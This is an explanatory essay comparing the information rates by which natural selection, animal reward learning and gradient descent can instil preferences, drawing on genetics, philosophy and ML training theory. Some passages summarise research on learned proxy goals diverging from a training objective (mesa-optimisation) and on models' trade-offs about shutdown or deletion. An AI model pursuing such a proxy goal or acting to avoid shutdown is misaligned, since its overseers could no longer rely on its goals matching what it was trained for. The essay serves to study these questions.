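# How Quickly Preferences Form under Gradient Descent, Natural Selection and Animal Reward Learning

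## Preferences and the three processes that can produce them

Natural selection, reward learning in animals and gradient descent (the procedure by which engineers train neural networks) all change a system through many small adjustments, guided by some measure of success. Each can leave the system with a preference, meaning a lasting internal disposition to favour some outcomes over others, which shapes its choices across situations. A rat that works for sugar has a preference in this sense, and a language model that keeps picking one kind of task over another arguably does too. The three processes differ greatly in speed and in how much information they take in per step, and it is not obvious what those differences imply about the resulting preferences.

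### What counts as a preference

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". Scholars have long disagreed about what such a statement refers to. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, without reference to mental states. Most economists did not adopt so strict a definition. A middle course works best for comparing genes, brains and networks. It treats choices as evidence of a preference, and defines the preference as whatever inside the system produces those choices. This definition leaves open whether the system feels anything.

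A disposition to behave in some way is not enough for a preference. The encyclopedia's entry on *Desire* (2009) gives the standard objection that a woman who stutters is disposed to stutter but does not want to. Philosophers usually add beliefs to the definition, so that to want something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes will bring it about. This explains the phrase "across situations", since an animal that wants sugar will press a lever, pull a chain or climb a branch, whichever yields sugar.

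Whether language models meet this standard is partly an empirical question, and the results so far are mixed. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) offered 20 models pairs of tasks and made them carry out the one they chose. The models picked the shorter version of a task more often when the work was tedious, such as alphabetical sorting, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) gave eight models trade-offs involving shutdown, deletion or reduced computing hardware. Only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and scenario type showed meaningful coherence, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off. These findings are compatible, since a model may have a stable disposition about everyday tasks and nothing comparable about its own deletion. It is therefore safer to ascribe particular preferences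 to a model than a complete set.

### Reflexes, predictions and training targets

An animal's preference for sweet food is a good running example because biologists have studied every part of it. Part of the animal's response to sweetness is a reflex. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* describes how a rat sticks out its tongue rhythmically, in bouts of up to several seconds, when researchers run sugar solution into its mouth. The rat can do this without having an alternative to choose from or knowing what the movement achieves.

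Pressing a lever for sugar can be goal-directed. According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, an action is goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of its consequences and the animal wants those consequences at that moment. Experimenters check both with a devaluation test. In the version described in *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, an animal learns to get food pellets by one action and sucrose solution by another, then eats its fill of one of them. In an older version, Adams made the reward unattractive by pairing it with a drug that causes nausea. The animals then returned to the lever, which delivered nothing during the test. *Investigating habits* reports that those with a moderate amount of training pressed less. Without receiving the reward, they could not have learned during the test that it had become unattractive, so they must have combined what they knew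 about the lever with what the reward was now worth to them. If the sight of the lever had simply triggered a habitual press, they would have pressed as much as before.

Predictions are also distinct from preferences. A rat that has just eaten its fill may still expect sugar at the end of a corridor but not go to get it. Philosophers describe this as a difference in direction of fit. PhilPapers' *desire and motivation* summarises the idea by saying that a belief functions to match the world, while a desire functions to make the world match it.

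The line is harder to draw for language models, because most of their training consists of prediction. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for it inside the network in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They illustrate it with ice cream, which a system may represent as cold (a description) or as good (an evaluation). They had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks, turned the choices into a score for each task, and fitted a weighted sum of the network's internal activity to those scores. The sum predicted the scores of unseen tasks with a correlation of about 0.87. They then pushed the network's activity along the direction defined by the weights for one task and against it for the other. The model chose a given task about 1% or about 99% of the time, depending on the sign of the push, while an equally large push in a random direction had no effect.

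When a prompt told the model to play an evil character, harmful tasks moved above harmless ones on the scale defined by the direction, while a comparison system that encodes only the text showed no such reversal. This suggests that the direction reflects a real evaluation inside the network, not merely the topic of a task. The result also makes the word "lasting" harder to apply, since a disposition that reverses when the prompt changes belongs at least partly to the character the model is playing.

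The training target is what the outer process selects or rewards, such as reproductive success, prediction accuracy or a task score. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish what a system is optimised to do from what, if anything, it optimises for. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer chose its shape for that purpose, but the cap pursues nothing. If a trained system pursues something, they call its internal goal the mesa-objective and the outer criterion the base objective.

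A system can come to favour something other than its training target without anyone noticing. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in a maze where every door is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward throughout training. An observer could learn which of the two the agent had come to favour only by testing it in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. If the agent favours redness, then redness is a proxy, something that went along with the training target during training and that the system came to favour in its place.

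Sweetness is a proxy for reproductive success, roughly as redness is a proxy for doors. *Disrupting the Gut–Brain Axis* notes that sweetness reliably predicted energy-dense food in ancestral environments. Calorie-free sweeteners now break that link. An animal can like sugar without any concept of offspring. We also can't always infer a preference from the training target. Wang and colleagues point out that developers often reward models for doing tedious work, yet the models tend to avoid it. Their results only suggest this conclusion, because the experiments did not vary the training.

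### How natural selection works

Suppose that some animals in a population carry a gene variant, or allele, that makes sugar more attractive to them. They find more energy-rich food and on average leave slightly more offspring. The offspring inherit the allele, so its share of the population rises, and the same thing happens again in the next generation. In the simplest model, if a fraction *p* of the population carries the allele, and carriers leave 1 + *s* offspring for every one that the others leave, the next generation's fraction is

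p′ = p(1 + s) / (1 + ps).

If an allele's share *p* is 10% and its advantage *s* is 5%, its share in the next generation is about 10.4%. Selection changes the population once per generation and does not change the genes of a living animal. *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (Read the Sequences) imagines a line of sugar-eating ancestors lasting 2,763 generations before such an allele becomes universal. The number is invented, but the change does accumulate slowly.

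Natural selection builds preferences into an animal's wiring. *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits* reports that most newborn mammals, including humans, already prefer sweetness. *The sweet taste quality is linked to a cluster of taste fibers* cites an experiment in which geneticists put a receptor for a bitter substance into the cells that mice normally use to detect sweetness. The mice became strongly attracted to that substance, because their inherited wiring linked that type of cell to approach behaviour whether or not the food contained calories.

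Selection also has to maintain such wiring against mutation. *From the ultrasonic to the infrared* describes a study in which Zhao and colleagues sequenced part of a sweet-receptor gene in 42 bat species. They found signs that selection had preserved the gene in all but three species, all vampire bats, which live on blood.

### How reward learning works

Within an animal's life, a faster process takes over. The animal does something, such as visiting a bush and eating a berry. The taste sets off an innate reward, a signal that the genome largely fixes. The brain compares this reward with what it expected, and the difference changes the connections between its cells, so that the bush and the act of going there gain or lose learned value. A common textbook rule puts this as

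new value = old value + α × (reward − old value),

where α sets the size of the adjustment. With a reward of 1 and α at 0.2, the value of the bush climbs from 0 to 0.2 after the first visit, then to 0.36 and 0.49. Brains are more complicated than this, but the rule shows why learning is quick at first and then levels off.

*Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists confusing reward with value among the practical pitfalls of the field. Reward arrives now, whereas value is an estimate of future reward. Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine* uses a slice of Swiss cheese to illustrate the separate roles of evolution and learning. Evolution supplied the author's hunger, and he worked out for himself how to open the fridge. What natural selection produces thus becomes the training target for learning.

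The innate reward also includes more than sweetness. Mice without working sweet-receptor genes show no preference for artificial sweeteners but keep a weaker preference for real sugars, especially at high concentrations and in two-day tests, according to *Mechanisms and Functions of Sweet Reception in Oral and Extraoral Organs*. These longer tests give an animal time to connect a drink with its effects after swallowing, and *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* treats those effects as a partly separate source of food reward. An adult's fondness for a particular drink therefore has both inherited and learned parts, and a claim about how fast it formed has to specify which part.

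Some philosophers would say that preferences form earlier. Timothy Schroeder, whose view the *Desire* entry discusses, holds that desiring something consists in using representations of it to drive reward-based learning. On his account, a newborn desires sweetness before it has learned any way of getting it, whereas on the action-based account it does so only once it is disposed to act on what it believes.

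### How gradient descent works

A neural network is a large calculation whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, its weights. Training runs an example through the network and measures the error in the output. It then computes, for every weight, how a small change in that weight would alter the error. These figures together form the gradient. Finally it moves all the weights at once, each in the direction that lowers the error and in proportion to its own figure:

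new weight = old weight − η × (change in error per unit change in the weight),

where η is the step size.

A network with two weights can illustrate gradient descent. Its output is *w*₁ × 1 + *w*₂ × 2, which is 0.9 when the weights are 0.5 and 0.2. If the correct answer is 2, the squared error is 1.21. The gradient is −2.2 for the first weight and −4.4 for the second, so raising either weight slightly would reduce the error, and raising the second by the same small amount would reduce it about twice as much. A step size of 0.05 moves the weights to 0.61 and 0.42, which raises the output to 1.45 and cuts the error to about 0.30. Training a large language model repeats this process with billions of weights and a batch of examples per step.

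Natural selection doesn't produce a list of separate figures like that, because an animal's reproductive success is a single result for all of its genes together. How much this matters is disputed. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares liken the role of AI developers to that of natural selection, while Hubinger and colleagues offer evolution only as an evocative analogy.

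Developers of language models apply gradient descent in stages, with a different training target in each:

- **Pretraining** has the network predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word, across a large body of text. If a passage about tea continues with "sweet", the error depends on how little probability the network gave to "sweet". Every token supplies a correction of its own.
- **Supervised fine-tuning** uses the same calculation on example answers. The target is now to reproduce the kind of answer that the developers want.
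- **Outcome reinforcement learning** lets the model produce a whole attempt, called an episode, and gives it a single score. The update makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less so. Nothing in the score identifies which of perhaps thousands of tokens earned it.

A preference in the finished model may come from any of these stages or a combination of them, so the model's behaviour alone is not enough to determine when the preference formed.

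### Bits, bandwidth and capacity

A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. If sugar is in one of eight identical boxes, three yes-or-no questions are enough to locate it, because each answer can rule out half the remaining boxes. Finding the sugar therefore takes three bits of information, and choosing among *N* equally likely options takes log₂ *N* bits. A more predictable result provides less information on average. If a rat finds sugar behind a certain door 99 times in 100, the result of one more visit provides about 0.08 bits on average.

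People often conflate calendar time, number of steps, bandwidth and capacity when they call one process faster than another. Calendar time differs from the number of steps because a hundred generations take decades in mice but more than two thousand years in humans. Bandwidth is the most information that a process can add to the system per step, and capacity is the most that the genome or the network's weights can hold in total.

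| | Natural selection | Reward learning | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | a generation | a trial or experience | an update of the weights |
| Unit for bandwidth | bits per generation | bits per trial | bits per token or episode |
| Where information accumulates | gene frequencies in the population | connections in one brain | the network's weights |

None of these measures how complex a preference is. Calendar time depends on how long each step lasts, and many steps may only repeat what the system has already learned. Even when bandwidth is high, almost all of it may go to things other than preferences. Most of what a language model learns from its training text concerns grammar and facts, just as much of a genome's information concerns building the body. Capacity is only an upper limit, and a system can stay far below it.

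Complexity also depends on what the system already contains, so the relevant measure is description length, the number of bits needed to specify a preference given what is already available. The mice with the transplanted receptor acquired a new attraction from a small genetic change because the rest of the circuit was in place. Similarly, Gilg and colleagues found that adding "you adore cheese" to a prompt shifted a model's choices among tasks about cheese, and their internal measure tracked such shifts at a correlation of about 0.95. A short phrase was enough because the network could already represent cheese. The shift may last no longer than the prompt, but a lasting change could be just as short to specify.

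We need evidence on how many generations, trials or updates it takes for a system to reliably favour an outcome it did not favour before, and to keep favouring it in new situations. We also need to know how complex such a preference can become, in the distinctions it involves and the conditions it depends on.

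## How much information natural selection can add per generation

Natural selection adds information to a population when some animals leave more offspring than others, so the number of surplus offspring limits how much it can add. Researchers have tried to calculate this limit since at least 1961. Their estimates for mammals range from a fraction of a bit to several thousand bits per generation, mainly because they make different assumptions about how genes combine and what counts as information.

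### The old limit of about one bit

In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, Kimura (1961) measured genetic information by how unlikely a genetic make-up would be to arise by chance. Suppose that one animal in 16 carries a certain allele. If selection spreads the allele to the whole population, the probability that an animal carries it rises from 1/16 to 1, a gain of log₂ 16, or 4 bits.

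The population pays for this gain with what Kimura called the substitutional load, the fitness that it loses while a better allele replaces an older one. A simplified calculation shows how the two are related. If a fraction *p* of the animals carry an allele with a small advantage *s*, the population's average fitness falls short of the carriers' fitness by about *s*(1 − *p*). In the same generation the allele's share rises by about *sp*(1 − *p*). The shortfall per unit of rise is therefore 1/*p*, and *s* cancels out. Added up over the whole replacement, the shortfall comes to ln(1/*p*₀), where *p*₀ is the starting share, while the information gained is log₂(1/*p*₀). A stronger advantage makes the replacement quicker but costs more in each generation, and the total stays the same. This gives Kimura's formula:

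bits per generation = load per generation / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 × load per generation.

He put the load at 0.199, which yields about 0.29 bits per generation. At that rate, he estimated, animals have accumulated roughly 100 million bits since the Cambrian period began 500 million years ago.

*A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) restates a similar limit that Worden first derived in 1995 from the number of offspring. If each pair has *n* offspring and the population size stays constant, an average of two survive to breed. Selection can at most pick the best two, which provides log₂(*n*/2) bits of information. When 2 of 16 offspring survive, this gives log₂ 8, or 3 bits.

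Worden measures information in a species' traits, not its DNA. A species whose animals all have blue eyes has one more bit of information about eye colour than a species split evenly between blue and brown. Halving the spread of body weights around the same average also adds one bit. The limit applies to the species as a whole, so a million pairs with 16 offspring each gain at most 3 bits in total per generation. That total includes the gains in every trait under selection, from the immune system to the taste for sugar.

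Actual gains could be far smaller. Worden imagines a fish evolving a sense for electric fields that requires 40 bits of new design and raises fitness by 20%. The right 40 bits would almost never come together by chance, so the sense has to evolve in steps, such as ten steps that each add 4 bits and raise fitness by 2%. About one fish in 16 has the right 4 bits for the first step by chance, and the descendants of these fish need about 130 generations to make up half the population. Ten such steps take 1,300 generations, an average of 0.03 bits per generation, even without counting the wait for useful mutations.

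Worden allows for short-term exceptions. A mole's descendants could quickly regain working eyes if a single gene had switched them off and the rest of the instructions were still in the genome. He also concedes that his 1995 proof was not rigorous.

### The 25-megabyte calculation

*Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (Yudkowsky, 2007) extends this reasoning from the rate at which a genome gains information to the total it could hold. It estimates that selection in mammals adds roughly 1 bit per generation. Many mammals have more than four young per pair, which would allow more than 1 bit if selection were perfect, but selection does not always pick out the fittest.

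He then considered copying errors, which damage about one in 100 million DNA bases (the chemical letters of the genome) per generation in mammals. He relied on a principle known as "one mutation, one death". A mutation that always kills its carrier disappears with the first death, while one that kills one carrier in 10,000 may spread to 10,000 animals before it causes a death. In a population at equilibrium, deaths have to remove harmful mutations as fast as copying errors introduce them, so each harmful mutation leads to about one death, whether severe or mild. Protecting each meaningful base would then take the same amount of selection.

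Yudkowsky started from 1 bit of selection per generation and an error rate of 1 in 100 million, and concluded that selection could protect at most about 100 million bases. Each base is one of four, so it holds 2 bits, and the total is 200 million bits, or 25 megabytes. He inferred that nearly all of the 3 billion bases in the human genome must be junk.

Yudkowsky tested his bound with a simulation in which each pair had four children and the fitter half of the population bred, but the results did not match it. Wei Dai rewrote the program and reported that the amount of information the population could sustain rose with the inverse square of the mutation rate. A tenfold drop in the mutation rate allowed a hundredfold increase in information, where Yudkowsky had predicted a tenfold one. Yudkowsky added a note to the post withdrawing the 25-megabyte figure and advising readers not to cite it.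 He still believed that selection adds around 1 bit per generation, because that rate fits how long evolution has taken.

A wiki summary on LessWrong attributes the error to the assumption that each death removes only one mutation. Suppose the animals in a population carry 100 harmful mutations on average. With random mating, the number varies between animals by about √100, or 10, so the healthier half carries roughly 8 fewer than the average. If only that half breeds, the population can absorb about 8 new mutations per animal per generation without getting worse. The number of new mutations grows in proportion to genome length, but the spread between animals grows only with its square root. The two balance at a length proportional to the inverse square of the mutation rate, as in Wei Dai's simulation. This argument assumes that selection removes exactly the least fit half each generation,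 which real selection does not do.

Scott Aaronson raised a separate objection in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. Suppose a programmer may correct only a fixed number of bits in a program that otherwise grows by random changes and copying. The finished program may still contain far more working bits than the programmer chose, because the chosen bits interact with the rest. Yudkowsky agreed that a limit on how fast selection adds information does not limit the number of bases that change. When a gene is duplicated and one copy takes on a new function, a few changes produce a second long stretch of meaningful DNA. He maintained that selection would still have to protect every base in it against copying errors, but the simulation undermined this part of his argument.

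### Recombination and the square root of genome size

In 1999, the physicist David MacKay published a model in which a population can gain far more than 1 bit per generation. As Worden describes the model, a genome is a string of *G* bits, each either good or bad, and an animal's fitness is the number of good bits. In each generation, the population doubles through reproduction, and then the less fit half dies.

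Suppose each animal in a population has a genome of 100 bits, initially set at random. The animals have 50 good bits on average, with a standard deviation of √100 / 2, or 5. The fitter half average about 54. When these animals mate, each child receives a new mixture of its parents' bits, so the children also average 54 and vary nearly as much as the original population. Selection can therefore raise the average by almost as much again in the next generation. Without this mixing, called recombination, the descendants of the best animals soon take over and differ only through new mutations. MacKay found that a population without recombination gains up to about 1 bit per generation, whereas one with recombination can gain on the order of √*G* bits, where *G* is the number of bits in the genome.

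The number of good bits differs from the amount of information. A position that is good with a probability of 54% instead of 50% holds only about 0.005 bits of information, or roughly half a bit across all 100 positions. Each generation adds more information as the positions approach certainty. In a population large enough to avoid losing good bits by chance, the model takes about 20 generations to set all 100, an average of 5 bits per generation. For a genome of 100 million bits, the same calculation gives about 20,000 generations and an average of 5,000 bits per generation. MacKay's scaling therefore holds under a stricter definition of information, although the first few generations add very little.

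Worden disputes the relevance of the model. He complains that MacKay never properly defines the information he is counting, but his main objection is to additive fitness, the assumption that every good bit helps by the same amount whatever the other bits are. The way a protein folds depends on its whole sequence, so swapping its parts around freely would destroy its function. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell needs an enzyme for every step, so if one is missing, the others are of little use. Nerve cells in an eye or a brain have to connect to particular partners. Worden concludes that fitness is more like a product, which is zero if any factor is zero.

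This objection is convincing for a new enzyme or sense organ, where most partial improvements bring no benefit. It is weaker for traits that depend on many genes with small effects. If each of 1,000 alleles multiplies fitness by 1.01, selection can favour all of them at once, even though fitness is a product, because their effects on the logarithm of fitness add up. Genetic studies have found that many traits are of this kind. How fast a preference could evolve may therefore depend on whether it needs a new circuit or only a change to an existing one.

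### A limit that grows with population size

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, derived a more general limit that does not require additive fitness. They define information as the difference that selection makes to the outcome of evolution, comparing many runs from the same starting point with and without selection. If selection always puts the same bases at 10 positions in the genome, while the rest vary at random from run to run, it has added 20 bits.

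Selection usually shifts probabilities without fixing anything outright. For such cases the authors use a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D* = Σ (probability with selection) × log₂ (probability with selection / probability without selection),

where the sum covers all possible outcomes. If an animal would carry an allele with a probability of 50% without selection and 90% with it, the information is 0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2, or about 0.53 bits.

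Their limit on the gain per generation is

gain ≤ *k* × *N* × mean cost of selection.

Here *N* is the number of animals in the population, and *k* is the number of parents of each animal that selection helps to choose. It is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. The cost of selection measures how much reproductive success varies between genotypes (complete genetic make-ups), and "mean" refers to the average over the states that the population might be in. For a population in a given state, the cost is

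*C* = Σ *x* × *w* × log₂ *w*,

where the sum runs over the genotypes present, *x* is a genotype's share of the population and *w* is its relative fitness. An animal with a *w* of 1.2 can expect 20% more offspring than average. Since *w* refers to expected offspring, differences that are due to luck alone do not count. If half the population has a *w* of 1.2 and the other half 0.8, the cost is 0.6 × log₂ 1.2 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.8, or about 0.03.

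Producing the next generation involves drawing *kN* parents from the current one. Without selection, each draw picks a genotype with a probability equal to its share, *x*, and selection changes that probability to *x* × *w*. *C* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these two sets of probabilities, so it measures how much information selection contributes to one draw. The draws are independent, so together they contribute *kN* × *C*. Selection affects the next generation only through these draws, so the population cannot gain more information than this total.

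The formula also reproduces the old limit. If one in eight of the young survive to breed, and their genes alone determine which, the survivors have a relative fitness of 8 and the others 0. The formula then gives ⅛ × 8 × log₂ 8 = 3 bits, the same as Worden's figure for 2 survivors out of 16. The early limits in effect took this value for a single draw as the whole gain. Hledík and colleagues allow for a separate contribution from every draw, so their ceiling is about *N* times as high.

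They illustrate this with a population whose effective size is 10,000, *k* = 2 and a cost of 0.03. Selection can then add at most 2 × 10,000 × 0.03 = 600 bits per generation. A million generations at that rate would add 600 million bits, about 10% of the human genome's raw storage. They consider this unlikely to have happened, because some of the selection was probably strong, which makes it inefficient, and selection may also have changed direction and undone earlier adaptation.

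An extreme case shows why strong selection is inefficient. Suppose one animal in an asexual population of 100 carries a new allele, and selection allows only this animal to reproduce. Its relative fitness is 100, so the cost of selection is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, and the maximum gain from 100 draws is about 660 bits. The actual gain is only 6.6 bits, because selection has raised the allele's chance of taking over from 1% to 100%. All 100 draws picked the same parent, so the last 99 added no information to the first. The population has gained one bit per unit of cost, as under the old limit.

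When selection is weak, the allele's frequency changes much as it would by chance. Almost all the cost of selection goes into making the allele slightly more likely to take over eventually, and very little into making it take over sooner. The information gained can then approach *N* bits per unit of cost. But each weakly favoured allele adds very little information, so a population can gain hundreds of bits per generation only if selection acts on a great many positions at once.

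The 600-bit figure is therefore an upper bound that depends on favourable conditions, and nobody has measured a natural population gaining information at that rate. Worden's electric fish and MacKay's string of bits are both possible within that bound. The old limit still gives a reasonable idea of how slowly a few strongly selected genes can change, but it is wrong as a general law because it leaves out what recombination and weak selection can achieve across a large genome.

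### From the population to the trait

Hledík and colleagues calculate the information at three levels: the mix of genotypes in the population, the genotype of a single animal, and the animal's traits, which include its behaviour. The amount never increases from one level to the next.

Selection can add less information to a trait than to the genotype behind it. For example, suppose selection has raised the probability that an animal carries a sugar-liking allele from 50% to 90%, which adds 0.53 bits to the genotype. Suppose also that 80% of carriers and 20% of other animals end up liking sugar, because upbringing and chance play a part. The probability that an animal likes sugar has then risen from 50% to 74%, which is only about 0.17 bits by the same formula. Selection can influence the trait only by changing which genes animals carry, so upbringing and chance can reduce the information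 but cannot add to it.

Watkins's *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel* uses a thought experiment to distinguish the information in a population from the information in a single animal. A geneticist, Alice, is in prison and can send messages to her colleague Bob only by breeding fruit flies. She chooses which flies may breed over many generations and then releases them. Bob catches one fly, reads its genome and decodes the message. If Bob could catch many flies, Alice could encode a message in the proportions of different types in a single generation, but no individual fly would carry more than a tiny part of it. Watkins allows Bob only one fly because each member of a species has to carry the instructions for building an animal of that species.

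The ceiling of *kN* × *C* applies to the population as a whole, so the total information that selection builds up in a single genome or in an animal's innate preferences can be smaller. When mutations are rare, most animals carry the same alleles, so a single genome holds nearly as much of this information as the population does. A particular preference may hold far less than the genome, because most of the genotype has nothing to do with that preference.

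### Keeping information in the face of mutation

Selection also has to preserve the information a population already has. In one simulation, Hledík and colleagues switched on selection for one of two alleles at a single place in the genome. The information rose, then levelled off once mutation was introducing the worse allele as fast as selection was removing it. Selection continued in every later generation, although the population gained no more information. The amount of selection in a population is therefore a poor guide to how fast new preferences are forming, since much of it may go into maintaining old ones.

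How much information selection can maintain depends on how it is stored. If selection keeps a short genome exactly right, Watkins finds that it can maintain about 0.69/*u* bits, where *u* is the probability of an error at each position and half the population breeds. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, this is about 690 bits. The information can also be spread over a very long genome, in which each position is only slightly more likely than chance to be right. In a large enough sexual population, the amount then grows with 1/*u*², and his formula gives about 115,000 bits at the same error rate. Asexual populations gain little from long genomes. Their maximum is on the order of log *N*/*u*, where *N* is the population size, so they would have to be impossibly large to match the sexual population.

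A larger simulation by Hledík and colleagues shows information stored in this way. It followed a population of 40 with 1,000 places in the genome, at each of which the better allele raised fitness by 1%. At equilibrium, animals carried the better allele at about two thirds of these places, compared with half without selection. Each place held 0.088 bits, for a total of 88 bits, and the cost of selection was only 0.0012 per generation. Selection had shifted the trait far from the value expected by chance, although no single gene would have looked important.

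These results also explain why a figure like 25 megabytes doesn't follow from the mutation rate alone. Under weak selection with recombination, a population can maintain at most about *N*/*u* bits per unit of cost. With a population (*N*) of 10,000, an error rate (*u*) of 1 in 100 million and a cost of 0.03, this comes to 30 billion bits, several times what the human genome can store. Hledík and colleagues infer that genome size or some other factor is usually the tighter limit. They caution that strong selection, interactions between genes, and linkage (the tendency of neighbouring genes to be inherited together) reduce what real populations can maintain.

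Shadrin and Parkhomchuk (2014), in *Drake's rule as a consequence of approaching channel capacity*, take a different view of how much more information a species can add. Drake's rule is that related species have a similar number of functional mutations per genome in each generation, even when their genomes differ enormously in size. Their model explains this by assuming that every species maintains close to the most information it can at its mutation rate. If they are right, a species can usually acquire new information only by losing some of the old. Watkins leaves open whether natural selection would ever produce the thinly spread codes that make the largest totals possible.

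### The size of the genome and the share for motivation

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which can store 2 bits, so its physical capacity is about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Kimura's estimate of the information animals have accumulated since the Cambrian is less than 2% of this.

Less than 15% of the human genome is under detectable selection, according to figures cited by Hledík and colleagues. At 2 bits per base pair, that part would hold at most 900 million bits. It probably holds fewer, because different sequences can often do the same job. For example, several combinations of bases can code for the same amino acid. The rest of the genome may also hold considerable information, because selection too weak to detect at any one position could add up over billions of positions.

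Only part of this information concerns the brain. Worden roughly estimates how much by assuming, for illustration, that a tenth of a bit per generation went into the nervous system. Animals have gone through about 100 million generations in the last half billion years, which gives about 10 million bits, or little more than a megabyte, as an approximate upper limit on the inherited design of any animal's brain. By the same reasoning, he concludes that humans share about 99% of their brain design with other primates, since the human brain has been expanding for only about 2 million years. Both results depend on the old limit. Under the higher limit of Hledík and colleagues, selection could in principle have added the same 10 million bits in fewer than 20,000 generations.

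No one knows how many of these bits concern motivation. Worden's tenth of a bit is an assumption, and it covers the whole nervous system, including vision, movement and memory. It may not be possible to separate the bits for motivation from the rest, because a gene that changes how readily nerve cells fire can affect an animal's appetite, eyesight and coordination at once.

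## How much information gradient descent can add to a network

Natural selection can add information to a population only to the extent that reproductive success varies, and gradient descent is similarly limited by its training signal. One update may change billions of weights, but it cannot contain more information about the training target than the signal that produced it. That signal ranges from about 16 bits for a single token of text to a tiny fraction of a bit for an attempt at a very hard task.

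### Bits per token

The information that a token supplies during pretraining is its surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂ (probability that the network gave to the token).

If the next word in a text about tea is "sweet" and the network gave it a probability of 1/8, the word supplies 3 bits. It would supply about 10 bits at a probability of 1/1,000 and none at a probability of 1.

The average information per token falls as the network learns. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the decline in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, so identifying one takes roughly 16 bits for an untrained network. This drops to about 11 bits once the network has learned how common each token is. Context then makes the next token much more predictable, and Ord settles on about 3 bits for most of pretraining.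 *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives about 1 bit per token as typical, though this depends on the text and the size of the model.

The sum of the tokens' surprisals over the first pass of training is an upper limit on how much information the network would need to memorise the dataset. If two people start with identical untrained networks, one can send the other a text by using the network's predictions to encode each token in as few bits as possible, with both training their networks on each token before the next is sent. The networks stay identical, so the receiver can decode the message, and its total length is the sum of the surprisals. A million tokens with a surprisal of 1 bit each therefore contain at most a million bits that the network did not already have.

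Much of this information helps to predict only the text it came from. If a text reports the result of a coin toss, the word "heads" supplies 1 bit that does not help with any other prediction. The network can memorise the result or ignore it. Late in training, when the network has learned most of the regular patterns, a larger share of the remaining surprisal comes from details like this.

Supervised fine-tuning also supplies up to 1 bit per token, so a thousand example answers of 500 tokens each supply up to 500,000 bits.

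### Bits per episode

If the score in outcome reinforcement learning is simply success or failure, and the model succeeds with probability *p*, an attempt supplies on average

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

bits, which is the entropy of the reward. At a success rate of 50% this is exactly 1 bit, the maximum. At a success rate of 1%, a success supplies 6.6 bits but happens once in a hundred attempts, while each failure supplies only 0.014 bits. The average is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 0.08 bits. A model that never succeeds learns nothing from its failures, because it could have predicted them all.

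Low success rates also make training erratic. Developers commonly have a model attempt each problem several times and compare each score with the group's average. If every attempt fails, no attempt is better than average and the weights do not change. With 32 attempts and a 1% success rate, this happens on about 72% of problems.

Supervised learning shows the model the right answer, which supplies 3 bits on a question with eight equally likely answers. Telling the model only whether its own guess was right supplies about 0.54 bits. With two equally likely answers, both methods supply 1 bit, because a wrong guess reveals the right answer. The gap grows with the number of possible answers. An untrained network that had to guess the next token out of 100,000 would get less than 0.0002 bits per guess, and would need about 300,000 guesses for a 95% chance of hitting the right one. Learning whether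 a guess was right can never supply more information than the right answer would, since anyone who knows the answer can work out whether the guess was right.

Developers can get more information from each attempt by choosing problems that the model solves about half the time, or by having a game-playing program compete against a copy of itself, which keeps its chance of winning near 50%. They can also use finer scores. A score with eight grades allows up to 3 bits per attempt, and one stored as a 32-bit number allows up to 32 in theory, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few.

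Human judgements have similar limits. When a person compares two answers and picks the better one, the choice supplies at most 1 bit. If the model could already predict the choice nine times out of ten, the choice supplies 0.47 bits on average. Ranking four answers supplies up to 4.6 bits, because there are 24 possible orders. A hundred thousand comparisons contain at most 100,000 bits about what people prefer, or 12.5 kilobytes. Developers often train a second network on such comparisons and use it to score many more of the model's answers. Its scores can reflect a good deal of information that the comparisons did not contain, which comes from the second network's own pretraining.

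### What a reward contributes to an update

It may seem odd that a change to billions of weights could contain only 1 bit about the reward. Thinking Machines derives the limit for policy gradient methods, the standard family of methods for this kind of training. In the simplest version,

update = direction × advantage.

The direction is the change to the weights that would make the model's attempt more probable. The advantage is a single number, which measures how much better the attempt scored than expected. Suppose we do not know whether a developer rewards short answers or polite ones. For a given attempt by a given model, the direction is the same under both rules, because it depends only on what the model wrote. Only the advantage can differ. We therefore have

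information about the reward rule in one update ≤ *H*(advantage),

given everything that happened earlier in training. If the advantage can take *B* different values, the limit is log₂ *B* bits, however large the network.

This limit is specific to one method. Thinking Machines points out that an algorithm could take in far more information per episode if it also trained the model to predict its observations, such as the output of a program the model has just run.

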